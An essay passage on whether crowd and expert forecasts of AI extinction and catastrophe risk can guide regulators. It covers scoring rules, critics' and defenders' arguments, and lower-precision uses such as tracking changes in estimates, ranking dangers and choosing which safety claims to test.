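A forecaster can also rely on a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, much as seismologists do for earthquakes. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how AI technology and the governments that regulate it will develop.

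Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster systematically exaggerates small risks. They imagine two people who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion questions to tell reliably from their Brier scores which of them is better.

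This is too pessimistic, because organisers can give both people the same questions, which cancels out the luck that affects both scores. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest could be dropped because the two people answer them identically. Asking a thousand questions about unlikely events would be a large but possible project. The pessimistic argument is much stronger for estimates like one in a million, and the part about whether skill at other questions carries over to AI doesn't depend on scoring.

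Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to become an AI researcher or a forecaster and how forecasts are scored. The logarithmic rule that some forecasting sites use gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens. A person who thinks the true risk could be anywhere between one in a million and 1% therefore does best to answer near the top of that range.

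If a forecaster thinks the two ends of her range are equally likely, her average is about 0.5%, which is the right number for deciding how much to spend on a precaution. It is an exaggeration only if a forecast should describe the middle of her range instead.

The argument for trusting superforecasters over AI experts, if a regulator had to choose, is that superforecasters have done better in past research. The scores from the 2022 tournament weaken this argument, since the experts were more accurate about AI and the two groups were about equal overall. Choosing between the groups also hides much of the disagreement within them. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

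### Replies to the critics

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, argues that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. For example, a legislator who holds a hearing about extinction has already judged the risk large enough to justify one. Published estimates give people a common starting point, so someone who is more worried than the experts can explain what she thinks they missed. Karger compares these estimates with surveys of economists, who have forecast inflation and growth since the 1960s.

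Economists soon learn what inflation was, but repeating an extinction forecast for decades would show how opinions changed without showing whether they were accurate. Karger accepts that both the experts and the superforecasters may be wrong, and that researchers don't know how to elicit very small probabilities well. His argument supports publishing the numbers as an aid to discussion more than using them as limits.

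Another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that changes in a forecast can be informative even when its level is uncertain. Its author is a product manager at Metaculus who used to work for FRI. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecast rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers published confident and contradictory opinions. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is only one successful example, and satellite pictures of troops provided far better evidence than anyone has about AI extinction.

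The same post gives an example about AI that illustrates the critics' concern. Someone estimates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a 1% chance of an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, then raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand after the attack. The estimate should rise to at most one in 10,000, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Even people who work with forecasts can easily make mistakes with numbers this small.

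Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, replied that uncertainty about extinction risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a claim about how likely extinction is. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asks why those policies shouldn't also have to work if it is high. They answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. Accepting that answer depends on seeing AI development as an ordinary activity rather than as a danger to other people that developers must justify creating.

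Another reader raised a problem that affects both sides. To know how much a rule would reduce the risk, a regulator needs an estimate of what would happen without it. Climate researchers can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But AI companies already work on making their products controllable because customers want that, so it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean. This is a good reason to specify the policy in the question, as the bioterrorism studies did with their safeguards.

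Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of test scores, military spending on AI and effects on jobs, because forecasters can build up a record on such questions. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out panel estimates for the steps of a cyberattack. It applies most strongly to forecasts of extinction by 2100, which have attracted the most attention.

### Uses that need less precision

No AI regulator appears to use a panel's probability of catastrophe to approve or restrict models. Karger has said he hasn't yet seen governments rely on subjective forecasts of this kind, partly because officials find it easier to act on an analyst's explanation than on an unexplained number from a crowd. A regulator could use panels in several other ways without knowing whether the true risk is 0.1% or 1%.

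A panel could warn the regulator that informed people are becoming more worried. Changes in individual estimates are more useful for this than the median. Suppose 60 panellists answer the same question a year apart, and 24 raise their estimates, nine lower them and 27 keep them the same. The median might not move. But if increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance of 24 or more increases among the 33 changes would be below 1%. The regulator could then read the panellists' explanations to find out what had changed. It should be cautious if most of them mention the same newspaper story, since the panellists may have reacted to publicity.

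Ranking dangers is also easier than estimating their probabilities. Someone who exaggerates every small probability tenfold will still put the dangers in the right order. The ranking can be wrong if people exaggerate some dangers more than others, perhaps because one has been in the news. Rankings can also change with the severity of the event. In 2022, superforecasters considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe but less likely to cause extinction. A regulator should therefore rank dangers separately for each level of harm it cares about.

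Panels can compare scenarios in the same way. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute can check at least one of these forecasts against official figures. A regulator would learn more if the scenarios differed only in a rule it could adopt, such as a duty to test models before using them internally.

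A panel may be most useful for deciding which of a developer's claims to check. Suppose a company says its safeguards block 99% of attempts to get help with making a virus. The regulator asks a panel to predict what share the safeguards will block when independent testers try to get past them next month, and the median answer is 85%. An agency with few evaluators could have them test those safeguards first, and the result would show whether the company or the panel was closer. The gap alone doesn't prove the company wrong, since it may know things the panel doesn't.
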